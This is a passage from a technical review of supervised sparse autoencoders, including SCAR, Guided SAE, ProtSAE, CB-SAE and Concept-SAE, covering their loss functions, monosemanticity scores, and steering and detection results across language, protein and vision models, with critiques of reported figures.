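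## Labels on reserved latents: SCAR and Guided Sparse Autoencoders

Supervising with concept labels takes fewer resources than training with a swap loss. *SCAR* (sparse conditioned autoencoder; Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) reserved one SAE latent for one concept, such as toxicity, and trained it to predict whether the concept was present.

### SCAR: one latent, one label

SCAR's encoder first computes a raw value for every latent, $h = Ex + a$. A top-K rule and a ReLU then turn these raw values into the sparse code. The label loss acts before both steps, on the raw value $h_0$ of the reserved latent:

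$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{recon}} + \mathrm{BCE}\big(\sigma(h_0),\, y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the label, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and BCE is cross-entropy for yes-or-no labels. Because the loss uses the reserved latent's value before the top-K rule is applied, the latent receives a training signal on every token, even where the rule drops it. This avoids the problem in the previous section, where the country latent lay just below the cut-off and got no gradient.

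The drawback is that the reserved latent can predict its label without being one of the $K$ latents used in the reconstruction. If $h_0$ is 2 on a toxic token, the predicted probability is 0.88, which is nearly right. But if $K$ other latents have larger values, the reconstruction leaves out the reserved latent, and its dictionary direction gets no gradient from that token.

Härle and colleagues trained SCAR on the MLP output of block 25 in Llama3-8B. Their labels came from RealToxicityPrompts (toxic and harmless text), AegisSafety (safe and unsafe content) and a set of Shakespeare's lines with modern versions. The reserved latent worked for both detection and steering, but steering failed with an SAE trained without the label loss.

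A different group, Srivastava, Zhu and colleagues (2025), extended SCAR to several concepts in *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse "Conditioned" Autoencoders*. Their version, M-SCAR, reserves eight latents in one SAE for toxicity, Shakespearean style and six emotions. It detected toxicity and style with an AUROC above 0.90, about as well as separate SCAR models, and could make text more Shakespearean and less toxic at once. They did not determine how many concepts one SAE can hold or whether closely related ones interfere.

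### The Guided SAE objective

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, developed the idea into the Guided Sparse Autoencoder (G-SAE). It reserves the first few latents, one per labelled concept, and leaves the others free. With $S$ for the reserved set, the code and the loss are

$$c = \sigma\big(\mathrm{TopK}(Ex + a)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2} \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\Big(y_i \log c_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-c_i)\Big)$$

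The top-K rule replaces a sparsity penalty. Dividing the reconstruction error by the activation's squared length puts it on a similar scale to the label loss, and the two terms have equal weight by default. The label loss is an average over concepts, so with 24 concepts, each has 1/24 of the weight it would have alone.

Suppose a token belongs to an email address, the email latent is at 0.8 and the username latent is at 0.3. The two latents add 0.22 and 0.36 to the sum, respectively. The loss pushes a reserved latent up on tokens of its own concept and down on tokens of the other labelled concepts. It doesn't restrict the free latents, which may also encode email addresses.

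Unlike SCAR, G-SAE applies the label loss after the top-K rule, so a reserved latent that the rule drops gets no gradient. The formula would also give a dropped latent a value of 0.5, because that is the sigmoid of zero. But Härle and colleagues describe 0 as absence, so they presumably apply the sigmoid only to the latents that the rule keeps.

### The labelled data

The main experiments use the residual stream of Llama3-8B, after block 3 for writing style and after block 11 for toxicity and privacy. Each SAE has 24,576 latents and keeps 2,048 of them active per token, which is half the number of dimensions in the residual stream. This is dense for an SAE and makes it easy to spread one concept across many latents.

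For toxicity, Härle and colleagues turned the graded scores in RealToxicityPrompts into yes-or-no labels at a threshold of 0.5. For style, Shakespeare's original text has the label 1 and its modern equivalent 0. For privacy, they used the pii-masking-300k dataset, which marks 24 kinds of personal information word by word, such as names, phone numbers and addresses.

The toxicity and style labels apply to whole texts, so every token inherits the label of its text. "You" is labeled toxic in "You are an idiot" but not in "You are a friend". The model's activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation at "You" is the same in both sentences, and no latent can match both labels. Härle and colleagues expect such tokens to average out over a large dataset.

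### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

A latent is monosemantic if it represents only one concept. To measure this, Härle and colleagues train decision trees to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. A decision tree classifies a text by applying a series of tests, such as whether latent 12 is above 0.4.

The first component is capacity, $a_0$, the accuracy of the single latent that separates the texts best. The second, local disentanglement, is the loss of accuracy when that latent is unavailable. If $a_p$ is the accuracy of the best latent left after removing the top $p$, then

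$$\mathrm{FMS}_{\mathrm{local}}@p = 2\,(a_0 - a_p)$$

The factor of 2 stretches the result to the range from 0 to 1, since guessing already gives 0.5. The third component, global disentanglement, falls if extra latents improve the classification. Let $a^{\mathrm{cum}}_i$ be the accuracy after adding $i$ latents to the best one, and let $n$ be the number at which accuracy is almost perfect:

$$\mathrm{FMS}_{\mathrm{global}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a^{\mathrm{cum}}_i - a_0\big)$$

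The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) multiplies capacity by the average of the other two:

$$\mathrm{FMS}@p = a_0 \cdot \frac{\mathrm{FMS}_{\mathrm{local}}@p + \mathrm{FMS}_{\mathrm{global}}}{2}$$

With several concepts, the final score is the mean over all of them. Here is the calculation for two invented SAEs and one concept:

| | Plain SAE | Guided SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best latent | 0.70 | 0.90 |
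| Best accuracy after removing it | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy with 1, 2 and 3 extra latents | 0.80, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.94, 0.97, 1.00 |
| Local | 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 | 2 × 0.25 = 0.50 |
| Global | 1 − (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30)/3 = 0.80 | 1 − (0.04 + 0.07 + 0.10)/3 = 0.93 |
| FMS@1 | 0.70 × 0.42 = 0.29 | 0.90 × 0.715 = 0.64 |

If no latent carries any information about the concept, the FMS is 0.25 rather than 0, so ratios between scores mean little. In that case, every accuracy is 0.5, the local score is 0, and the global score is 1 because extra latents do not help.

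The global component also does not measure how many latents share a concept. If the plain SAE's accuracy rose from 0.70 to 1.00 in thirty equal steps instead of three, its global score would increase from 0.80 to 0.845.

More fundamentally, the FMS tests whether the concept is confined to one latent, but not whether that latent also responds to other things. If a toxicity latent also fires on recipes, its score doesn't drop unless the test set includes recipes. The privacy data are stricter because the negatives include 23 other kinds of personal information. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, instead measure how coherent the inputs that activate a latent are. Their score needs no labels, but they tested it only on vision and vision-language models.

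### Monosemanticity and detection results

The baseline is a plain SAE trained in the same way on the same data, without the label loss.

| Concept | SAE | Best latent | Local@1 | Global | FMS@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Plain | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Toxicity | Guided | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | Plain | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Shakespearean style | Guided | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
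| Privacy (mean of 24) | Plain | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Privacy (mean of 24) | Guided | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

Guidance raised every score. The score for toxicity rose least, and Härle and colleagues suggest that toxicity is several concepts, such as profanity and hate speech, rather than one. In one of their examples, the guided SAE's second-best latent for toxicity fired only on a swear word.

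For each of the 26 concepts, the best latent was the one reserved for it. The plain SAE needed 41 latents on average to match the accuracy of one guided latent, and more than 750 for IP addresses, usernames and phone numbers. Guided latents also separated the presence of a concept from its absence more clearly, with an average rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.18 for the plain SAE. Some overlap remained between neighbouring labels, as given names weakly activated the latent for last names.

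The local scores show how much of each concept remains outside its reserved latent. For toxicity, a score of 0.14 means that removing the reserved latent lowered accuracy by only 0.07, from 0.78 to 0.71. For style and privacy, accuracy after removal was about 0.72. For all three concepts, the best remaining latent did at least as well as the best latent in the plain SAE. Guidance therefore added a good latent for each concept without removing the concept from the other latents, as expected, since the loss does not restrict the free latents.

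The plain SAE may also be a weak baseline, since it learned only from these small datasets. Härle and colleagues tested a public SAE for Llama-3-8B, trained without labels on 8.5 billion tokens of general text. Its FMS@1 was 0.42 for toxicity, above the guided SAE's 0.37, but only 0.37 for style and 0.24 for privacy, both well below the guided scores. The paper's main text describes these figures as results of guided pretraining, but its appendix identifies them as the unlabelled SAE's. The two SAEs differ in width and training, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the labels matter less for toxicity than they appear to in the main table.

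Adding the label loss to this public SAE after it had been trained took only a few million tokens. The scores rose to 0.49 for toxicity, 0.46 for style and 0.33 for privacy. A measure of how well the language model performs on reconstructed activations, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.991 to about 0.977 for toxicity and style and to 0.897 for privacy. *AlignSAE* also adds the label loss for its reserved latents to an SAE that has already been trained.

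The SAEBench results are mixed, though Härle and colleagues conclude from them that guidance leaves an SAE's general abilities intact. In the SAEs trained from scratch on the privacy data, the language model performed better with guided reconstructions than with unguided ones (0.688 against 0.572), but the squared error doubled from 0.131 to 0.264. The absorption score rose from 0.061 to 0.414 on the same data and from 0.338 to 0.607 on the toxicity data. The table marks higher absorption scores as better, but feature absorption is a fault, so if the scores are raw absorption fractions, guidance made it much more common.

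### Why predicting a concept is not the same as causing it

The label loss trains each reserved latent as a logistic regression. Where the top-K rule keeps latent $i$, the gradients for its encoder row $w_i$ and its dictionary direction $f_i$ are

$$\nabla_{w_i} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{label}} = \frac{1}{|S|}(c_i - y_i)\,x, \qquad \nabla_{f_i} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{label}} = 0$$

The encoder row moves towards whatever predicts the label, but the direction that the investigator adds to the activation when steering gets no signal from the labels. Neither gradient involves the network's later layers, so the loss would be equally low if those layers did not use the information the latent reads.

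*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives an example from particle physics. One latent reliably tracked the quality of an event, but the part of the model that estimates an incoming neutrino's direction did not rely on it. Setting the latent to zero raised the angular error by 0.034 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated latents that fire equally often (0.024 degrees). Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, draw a related distinction for language models between input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, and output features, which affect the model's output.

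The reserved direction is still not arbitrary, because the reconstruction loss trains it. Let $r$ be the part of the activation that the other latents leave unexplained. If the reserved latent predicts its label well, so that $c_i \approx y_i$, the direction with the smallest squared error is

$$f_i \approx \mathbb{E}[r \mid y_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid y_i = 0]$$

This is a difference of means, computed on what the free latents leave unreconstructed. In AxBench, the difference of means steered much better than the direction of a linear probe, although both detected concepts equally well. A guided latent has an encoder row like a probe and a dictionary direction like a difference of means, so it may steer reasonably well even though its label loss doesn't ensure this. However, if the free latents already reconstruct most of the concept, the remaining difference may be small and unrepresentative.

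### Steering and text quality

To steer, Härle and colleagues add the reserved directions to the residual stream, each rescaled to the length of the current activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \gamma_i \,\frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\lVert f_i \rVert}\, f_i$$

The strength $\alpha$ was −0.4 for toxicity, so the added vector was 40% as long as the activation. The factor $\gamma_i$ is 1 for a single concept. With several concepts, it makes suppression stronger where a concept is more active. The paper attributes the toxicity result to this factor, but the factor is always 1 when toxicity is the only concept.

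The success rate is the average of a concept rating and a language model's rating of grammar and coherence. PreADD and Model Arithmetic steer by combining predictions under different prompts, and ICV and DiffVec add a vector computed from labelled examples.

| Goal | No steering | Model Arithmetic | PreADD | ICV | DiffVec | Plain SAE | G-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
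| More Shakespearean | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Fewer privacy violations | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

G-SAE came first or tied for first in every row, and a language-model judge also preferred its text in direct comparisons. The margins were small for toxicity, where DiffVec reached 0.97 with 120 samples and the plain SAE reached 0.95. Unlabelled latents therefore don't always fail as they did in the SCAR experiments.

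The gain is larger for privacy, but the baseline is low. The unsteered model removes no privacy violations by definition, so its score of 0.41 implies a quality rating of about 0.82. If quality had stayed at that level, G-SAE's 0.53 would mean it removed 24% of the violations, and the plain SAE's 0.47 would mean it removed 12%. If quality fell, both removed more. The privacy experiment also used a steering strength of −3, although Härle and colleagues recommend strengths between −1 and 1 because stronger steering may push the model outside its normal range.

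Averaging the concept and quality scores can hide damage to the text, but a separate test measured grammar and spelling. In Llama3-8B, steering reduced toxicity by 91% and lowered the grammar and spelling score by 1.1%. In Gemma2-9B, the reductions were 93% and 0.8%. In Llama3-70B, toxicity fell by 86% but the grammar and spelling score fell by 12%, so steering that does little damage to a small model's text can do more to a larger model's.

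Unlike the label loss, these experiments show that adding the reserved direction changes the model's output, mostly in the intended way. They don't show that the unmodified model's output depends on the latent. Showing that would require removing the latent's contribution or running interchange interventions on it. Härle and colleagues did neither, so G-SAE has no interchange intervention accuracy to compare with that of DAS.

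### ProtSAE: forcing labelled latents into the reconstruction

A protein language model processes a protein as a sequence of amino acids, much as an ordinary language model processes text as a sequence of words. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies reserved latents to one such model, ESM2-15B. Its labels cover 77,647 proteins and describe each protein's functions, the processes it takes part in and its location in the cell. Another loss term encodes known relations between labels, for example that one function is a special case of another.

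They ran into the same weakness as SCAR, in which the reconstruction relied mostly on the free latents and the labelled ones contributed little. To fix this, they train a classifier to learn a direction for each concept from the labels and make the encoder use the same direction. The reconstruction loss can adjust only the length of the encoder's vector. When the classifier predicts that a concept is present, the method also raises the labelled latent to at least the average value of the free latents, so that it contributes to the reconstruction.

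Liu and colleagues tested removing each part separately. When the reconstruction loss could change the classifier's directions, reconstruction improved slightly but the AUROC for predicting protein functions fell sharply. Without the forced activation, fewer of the latents predicted to be active took part in decoding. At least in this model, reconstruction and supervision therefore conflict, and Liu and colleagues give priority to the labels.

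With both parts in place, the average AUROC was 0.797, compared with 0.565 for a top-K SAE and 0.751 for a linear probe on the original activations. The probe had a higher area under the precision-recall curve (0.522 against 0.487). To test steering, Liu and colleagues hid half of the amino acids in sequences related to seven concepts and let the model fill them in. Activating the matching latent made the predicted structures more similar to natural proteins with the desired property. As with G-SAE, this tests the effect of artificially activating a latent, not what the model normally uses it for.

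## Concept bottlenecks joined to sparse autoencoders in vision models

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts from its input, such as "striped" or "has a beak", and then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone. A person can therefore see which concepts led to a prediction and change the prediction by correcting them. According to *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), the original models needed concept annotations, while recent ones mainly rely on CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. CLIP can score how well any phrase fits an image, so it can supply labels for concepts that nobody has annotated.

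Two designs for vision models place the named concepts beside ordinary SAE latents to keep the information that a strict bottleneck would discard. A third keeps only the named concepts. All three leave the network under study frozen, unlike Steerling-8B, a language model that is trained together with its concept module.

### CB-SAE: scoring and pruning the latents

The Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoder (CB-SAE) starts from a trained SAE. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on a CLIP image encoder, using ImageNet photographs, and then gave each latent two scores.

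The interpretability score comes from CLIP-Dissect, which compares a latent's activity on a set of images with CLIP's scores for each concept on the same images. The concept that matches best becomes the latent's label, and the closeness of the match is the score.

The steerability score uses LLaVA, a model that passes an image encoder's activations to a language model. Kulkarni and colleagues show it a blank white image, set one latent to 50 at every image position, and ask "What is shown in this image? Use exactly one word!" The score is the similarity in meaning between the answer and the latent's label. A latent labelled "dishwasher" made LLaVA answer "Dishwasher", while one labelled "file cabinet" made it answer "Fax".

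Only 19% of the latents were above average on both scores, but the average is an arbitrary threshold. When Kulkarni and colleagues instead used the steerability of CLIP's own neurons as the threshold, the share rose to 29%.

The SAE also lacked a latent for many concepts. In one ImageNet-based list, 27% of the 4,729 concepts were not the label of any latent, and in another, 45% of the 7,827 were not. This count is rough because each latent gets only its best label, so "puppy" counts as missing if "dog" fits every relevant latent slightly better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) also found a gap when it compared SAE latents with human-annotated attributes of birds, such as a striped belly. Even small groups of latents matched the attributes much less well than supervised linear probes did.

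To prune the SAE, Kulkarni and colleagues add the two scores and keep only the 30,000 latents with the highest totals. They then create a supervised latent for each concept on the user's list that is not already the label of a remaining latent.

### The concept autoencoder and its three losses

The supervised latents form a small linear autoencoder beside the pruned SAE, and the two reconstructions add up:

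$$c = E_{\mathrm{cb}}(x - b), \qquad \hat{x} = D'z' + b + D_{\mathrm{cb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(c)$$

Here $z'$ is the code of the pruned SAE, $D'$ contains its directions and $b$ is a shared shift. Training updates only the concept encoder $E_{\mathrm{cb}}$ and the concept decoder $D_{\mathrm{cb}}$, and the SAE's weights stay frozen. The reconstruction uses only the five largest concept values, while the label loss applies to all of them. As in SCAR, a concept therefore gets a training signal from its label even when the top-K rule excludes it from the reconstruction.

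The reconstruction loss is the usual squared error and trains both parts. The label loss trains only the encoder. Its targets are pseudo-labels, the scores that a small CLIP model gives each concept for each image. Let $c_k$ and $y_k$ be the lists of concept values and CLIP scores for concept $k$ over a batch of images. After normalizing both, Kulkarni and colleagues cube every entry and maximize the cosine similarity:

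$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{int}}(c, y) = -\sum_k \frac{c_k^3 \cdot y_k^3}{\lVert c_k^3\rVert_2\,\lVert y_k^3\rVert_2}$$

Cubing gives more weight to the images that show a concept most clearly. An image with twice another's value in both lists contributes 64 times as much to the product in the numerator, rather than 4 times.

The third loss is meant to make the latents steerable. It sends the reconstruction back through the concept encoder and compares the result with the same CLIP scores:

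$$\hat{c} = E_{\mathrm{cb}}(\hat{x} - b), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{st}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{int}}(\hat{c}, y)$$

This cyclic loss trains only the decoder. Kulkarni and colleagues reason that steering changes a concept's value, and the decoder then turns the new value into a new activation. They expect that training the encoder on reconstructions could make it worse at its job of reading natural activations. The encoder could also lower the loss by learning to recognize traces that the decoder leaves in reconstructions, even if natural activations contain none.

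Suppose the encoder computes its value for "fire" from the first coordinate of an activation, but the decoder's direction for "fire" is (0, 1). Raising the concept's value then changes only the second coordinate of the reconstruction, so encoding the reconstruction gives the same value for "fire" as before. The cyclic loss corrects this by turning the decoder's direction towards (1, 0).

However, the cyclic loss is computed without running LLaVA. If LLaVA recognizes fire from the second coordinate, the correction makes steering worse even though the loss falls. In general, the cyclic loss pulls the decoder towards the encoder's directions, which resemble those of a probe. In AxBench, probe directions detected concepts well but hardly worked for steering. A swap loss would avoid this problem but would need more computation.

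### Results on LLaVA and UnCLIP

Kulkarni and colleagues tested CB-SAE on two versions of LLaVA and on UnCLIP, which generates a new image from the CLIP activations of another. One LLaVA version uses CLIP as its image encoder and the other uses DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions. The table gives each score for the original SAE and then for CB-SAE. Monosemanticity measures the similarity among images that activate a latent. The first steering test sets all other latents to zero, and the second leaves them at their values for a white image.

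| Model | CLIP-Dissect | Monosemanticity | Steering, others at zero | Steering, white image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 0.154 → 0.244 | 0.517 → 0.556 | 0.198 → 0.261 | 0.203 → 0.250 |
| LLaVA with DINOv2 | 0.194 → 0.291 | 0.553 → 0.598 | 0.179 → 0.192 | 0.177 → 0.189 |
| UnCLIP | 0.058 → 0.092 | 0.540 → 0.594 | 0.642 → 0.659 | 0.654 → 0.664 |

Kulkarni and colleagues report average relative gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability. The interpretability figure averages gains of 50 to 59% on CLIP-Dissect with gains of 8 to 10% on monosemanticity. The steerability figure seems to be too high. It includes a 14.0% gain for LLaVA with DINOv2, but the two steerability scores for that model rose by only about 7% each, so 14.0% seems to be the sum of the two gains instead of their average. Using the average lowers the overall steerability gain to about 12%, most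 of which comes from LLaVA with CLIP.

Neither interpretability score is strong evidence. When Klotz and colleagues averaged the monosemanticity score over all latents, as Kulkarni and colleagues do, it hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones or from random activations. Kulkarni and colleagues used the CLIP-Dissect score to help decide which latents to keep, and they also took the labels for the new ones from CLIP. The score did still rise by similar proportions when they replaced the CLIP model behind it with six others of the same general kind.

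Scores for the separate groups of latents in LLaVA with CLIP show where the gains come from:

| Latents | CLIP-Dissect | Steering, others at zero | Steering, white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Deleted | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Retained | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Supervised | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Whole CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

The retained latents, whose weights never changed, score almost the same on their own as the whole CB-SAE. Most of the gain therefore comes from deleting low-scoring latents, which would raise the average even if no latent improved. The supervised latents raise interpretability a little further and slightly lower steerability. They still steer better than the average latent of the original SAE, and Kulkarni and colleagues point out that they cover the harder concepts, since the retained latents already cover the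 easier ones. Comparing them with the best original latent for each of these concepts would show more directly what the labels add.

The ablations fit this reading. Including the cyclic loss improved steerability by 2.9% and left interpretability about the same. A concept autoencoder for the whole list, without an SAE, was more interpretable than CB-SAE (0.308) but less steerable (0.238 and 0.232). Pruning by steerability alone gave the best steering but much lower interpretability. Steerability also depends on the model that receives the activations. Across the 1,329 supervised concepts that the LLaVA and UnCLIP versions share, the two sets of steerability scores had a correlation of only 0.06, although the versions also use different CLIP encoders and layers.

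### What pruning removes

Pruning deletes more than half of the dictionary. Kulkarni and colleagues set each latent of the original SAE to zero in turn and recorded how much the reconstruction error rose. The average increase was $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ for latents that are below average on both scores, which pruning targets, and $3.9 \times 10^{-6}$ for latents with two high scores, which it is most likely to keep. The low-scoring latents are thus about four times as important for reconstruction, which suggests that the paper is wrong to describe them as "largely inactive".

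The concept autoencoder seems to make up for much of this loss. When CLIP classified ImageNet photographs from reconstructed activations, its accuracy was 74.07% with the original SAE, 70.99% after pruning by steerability alone, and 73.78% with CB-SAE. However, this test only covers what CLIP needs to recognize ImageNet's object classes, and the supervised concepts come from a list made for ImageNet. The reconstruction could lose lighting, camera angle or scene layout with little effect on accuracy.

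Pruning also removes named concepts. CB-SAE has 32,169 latents, so about 2,169 are supervised, and the other 2,560 concepts on the user's list must have retained latents. The original SAE had latents for 3,445 of the concepts on the full list. Pruning therefore deleted every latent for roughly 885 concepts that the SAE had found without labels, and CB-SAE had to relearn them from CLIP.

Concepts outside the list have no such replacement. A latent gets a low interpretability score when no phrase on the list matches its activity, possibly because it is a meaningless mixture or because it represents something nobody thought to name. The pruning rule cannot distinguish between these cases, even though investigators hope to discover the second kind of latent with an SAE.

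### Concept-SAE: existence labels and masks

Concept-SAE learns its named concepts first and adds free latents afterwards. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, argue that a yes-or-no label contains too little information to separate a concept from its surroundings, so they also supervise where in the image it appears. Training has four steps:

1. A vision-language model states whether each concept, such as "beard", is present in an image. A segmentation model marks the concept's position with a mask. If the concept is absent, the mask becomes zero everywhere.
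2. A concept tokenizer learns to predict both labels from the network's activations. For each concept it outputs an existence score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 and a mask $m_i$.
3. With the tokenizer frozen, a concept aggregator learns to reconstruct the activations from these outputs alone. It first multiplies each mask by its score, so an absent concept contributes little.
4. With both parts frozen, 36 free tokens learn to reconstruct what remains.

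With $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{M}$ for the true scores and masks, the tokenizer's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tok}} = \lambda_1\lVert \mathcal{S} - s\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_2\lVert \mathcal{M} - m\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_3\lVert W_{\mathrm{merge}}\rVert_1$$

The last term encourages each concept to use few channels or image patches. The free tokens have the loss of an ordinary SAE, except that they only need to complete the concept reconstruction $\hat{x}_{\mathrm{concept}}$:

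$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{free}} = \lambda_1\lVert x - \hat{x}_{\mathrm{concept}} - \hat{x}_{\mathrm{free}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_2\lVert c_{\mathrm{free}}\rVert_1$$

The order of training matters because in G-SAE and SCAR, the free latents can reconstruct a concept before its reserved latent does. Here, the concept tokens take part in the reconstruction from the start, so the free tokens don't improve it by repeating what the concept tokens have already reconstructed. But the free tokens receive the full activation, so they can still encode any part of a concept that the aggregator reconstructs badly. Ding and colleagues call the two parts orthogonal, although they include no loss term that requires this.

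### What the Concept-SAE experiments test

Ding and colleagues applied the method to two image classifiers, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). They used ImageNet and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that the networks classify by gender.

The disentanglement test concerns position in the image, not the location of a causal variable in an activation. All the CelebA concepts are parts of the face, so the concept tokens should reconstruct the face better than the background. The localization ratio is the reconstruction error in the background divided by the error in the face. The paper's method had a ratio between 1.40 and 1.47 at three early ResNet layers, while a concept embedding model trained only on existence labels stayed close to 1.

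This shows that the masks have the intended effect, but not that "beard" is separate from "eyes", since the ratio treats the whole face as one region. The test also lacks an ordinary SAE as a baseline. One might do well, since *ConceptScope* (2025) reports that unlabelled SAE latents predicted annotated visual attributes with an $F_1$ of 0.72 and produced reliable segmentation masks.

Ding and colleagues tested editing on portraits that the classifier had got wrong. If it had misclassified a man as a woman, they raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1, and for the opposite mistake they lowered them to 0. They then replaced the network's activation with the edited reconstruction. This corrected many predictions, most often at the deeper layers of the ViT and at both shallow and deep layers of the ResNet. The edit has a causal effect, but the experimenter must know the right answer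 to choose its direction. Inserting the reconstruction without an edit would show how many predictions change because of the reconstruction alone.

The detection test uses adversarial images, which have small changes designed to make the classifier fail. Ding and colleagues measured the entropy of the concept scores, which is high when many scores are close to 0.5, and labelled an image as adversarial if its entropy exceeded a threshold. The AUROC was between 0.869 and 0.974 across the four combinations of network and dataset, compared with 0.828 to 0.901 for the best of six existing detectors. All the adversarial images came from one attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

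The averages behind this result don't fully support Ding and colleagues' claim that adversarial images consistently had higher entropy. In two early ViT layers on ImageNet, adversarial images had clearly lower entropy (0.171 against 0.225 for normal images in the first). At the ResNet layer used for detection on ImageNet, the averages were 0.186 for adversarial images and 0.185 for normal ones. An AUROC of 0.869 is surprising with such a small difference. It would require the entropy to vary very little between images or the two distributions to have quite different shapes.

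In the stability test, Ding and colleagues measured how far the attack shifted the concept scores at each layer, then retrained one layer at a time on a mixture of normal and adversarial images. In three of the four combinations, retraining helped most at the three layers with the largest shifts. For example, retraining the ViT layer with the largest shift on CelebA raised accuracy on adversarial images from 70.05% to 87.03%, while retraining the layer with the smallest shift raised it to 74.33%. Later ResNet layers have more weights to retrain, which may explain part of the pattern there, but the ViT's layers are all the same size. The concept scores therefore help locate fragile layers. The distance between the raw activations might locate them equally well, but Ding and colleagues do not compare the two.

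### A supervised autoencoder without free latents

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, fix the whole code in advance. They reserve a block of ten latents for each concept, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback". If a prompt contains the concept, its block takes learned values that are the same for every prompt, and otherwise the block is zero. The labels determine which latents are active, so the method needs no encoder and no sparsity penalty. Training fits the block values $Y$ and the decoder $W$ together:

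$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert X - W\sigma(Y)\rVert_2$$

The columns of $X$ are the activations to reconstruct. Here they are prompt embeddings, the vectors that Stable Diffusion 3.5 computes from the prompt before generating an image.

This dictionary is simpler than its blocks of ten latents suggest. Because concept $k$ has the same block values $y_k$ in every prompt, the decoder always turns them into the same vector $u_k = W_k\sigma(y_k)$, where $W_k$ is the part of the decoder for that block. The reconstruction for prompt $i$, with concepts $S_i$, is then

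$$\hat{x}_i = \sum_{k \in S_i} u_k$$

Makelov and colleagues' supervised dictionary has this form. El Harzli and colleagues suggest using larger blocks to separate concepts more finely, but in this version a larger block still produces only one vector. A larger block could help if an encoder set the values separately for each input, an extension they describe but did not train.

They trained the dictionary in 12 minutes on about 1,500 prompts that left out some combinations of attributes. They then changed brown hair to blond in settings where the training prompts never combined blond hair with blue eyes. The hair colour changed in all of the more than 50 images they inspected by eye. They note that hair colour may be an easy case and that edits sometimes change other parts of the image. These other changes may occur partly because they generate the image from the reconstruction, which lacks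 everything the concepts don't describe. Editing the original embedding by subtraction and addition, as Makelov and colleagues did with names, would keep that information.

### Information that no concept covers

The three designs differ most in what they do with the rest of the activation.

| Design | Source of the labels | Where other information goes |
|---|---|---|
| CB-SAE | CLIP's scores for each phrase | About 30,000 latents from the original SAE |
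| Concept-SAE | A vision-language model and a segmentation model | 36 free tokens, trained last |
| El Harzli and colleagues | The attributes written into each prompt | The reconstruction error, or the vectors of correlated concepts |

CB-SAE has by far the most room for unnamed features, but its free latents are frozen and have already passed a test that favours nameable ones. Concept-SAE's free tokens can adapt to whatever the concepts do not capture, but there are only 36 of them, too few to give many features a token each. El Harzli and colleagues state that their method cannot discover new features. Stammer and colleagues instead build a strict bottleneck from unlabelled SAE latents. They add one latent at a time, choosing those that best explain where the bottleneck's predictions still differ from an ordinary classifier's. The final prediction cannot use anything that the chosen latents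 miss.

### How label errors enter the dictionary

Errors in CLIP's scores can affect CB-SAE in several ways. Suppose CLIP gives "surfboard" a high score for every photograph of a beach. The label loss then trains the encoder to detect beaches, and the cyclic loss, which uses the same scores, trains the decoder to produce a direction that the encoder maps to "surfboard". CLIP-Dissect may then give the latent a high score, because it uses a related model that can make the same mistake. Errors also affect the choice of latents. If CLIP-Dissect wrongly labels a retained latent "surfboard", the concept counts as covered and never gets a supervised latent. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on CLIP-Dissect's accuracy.

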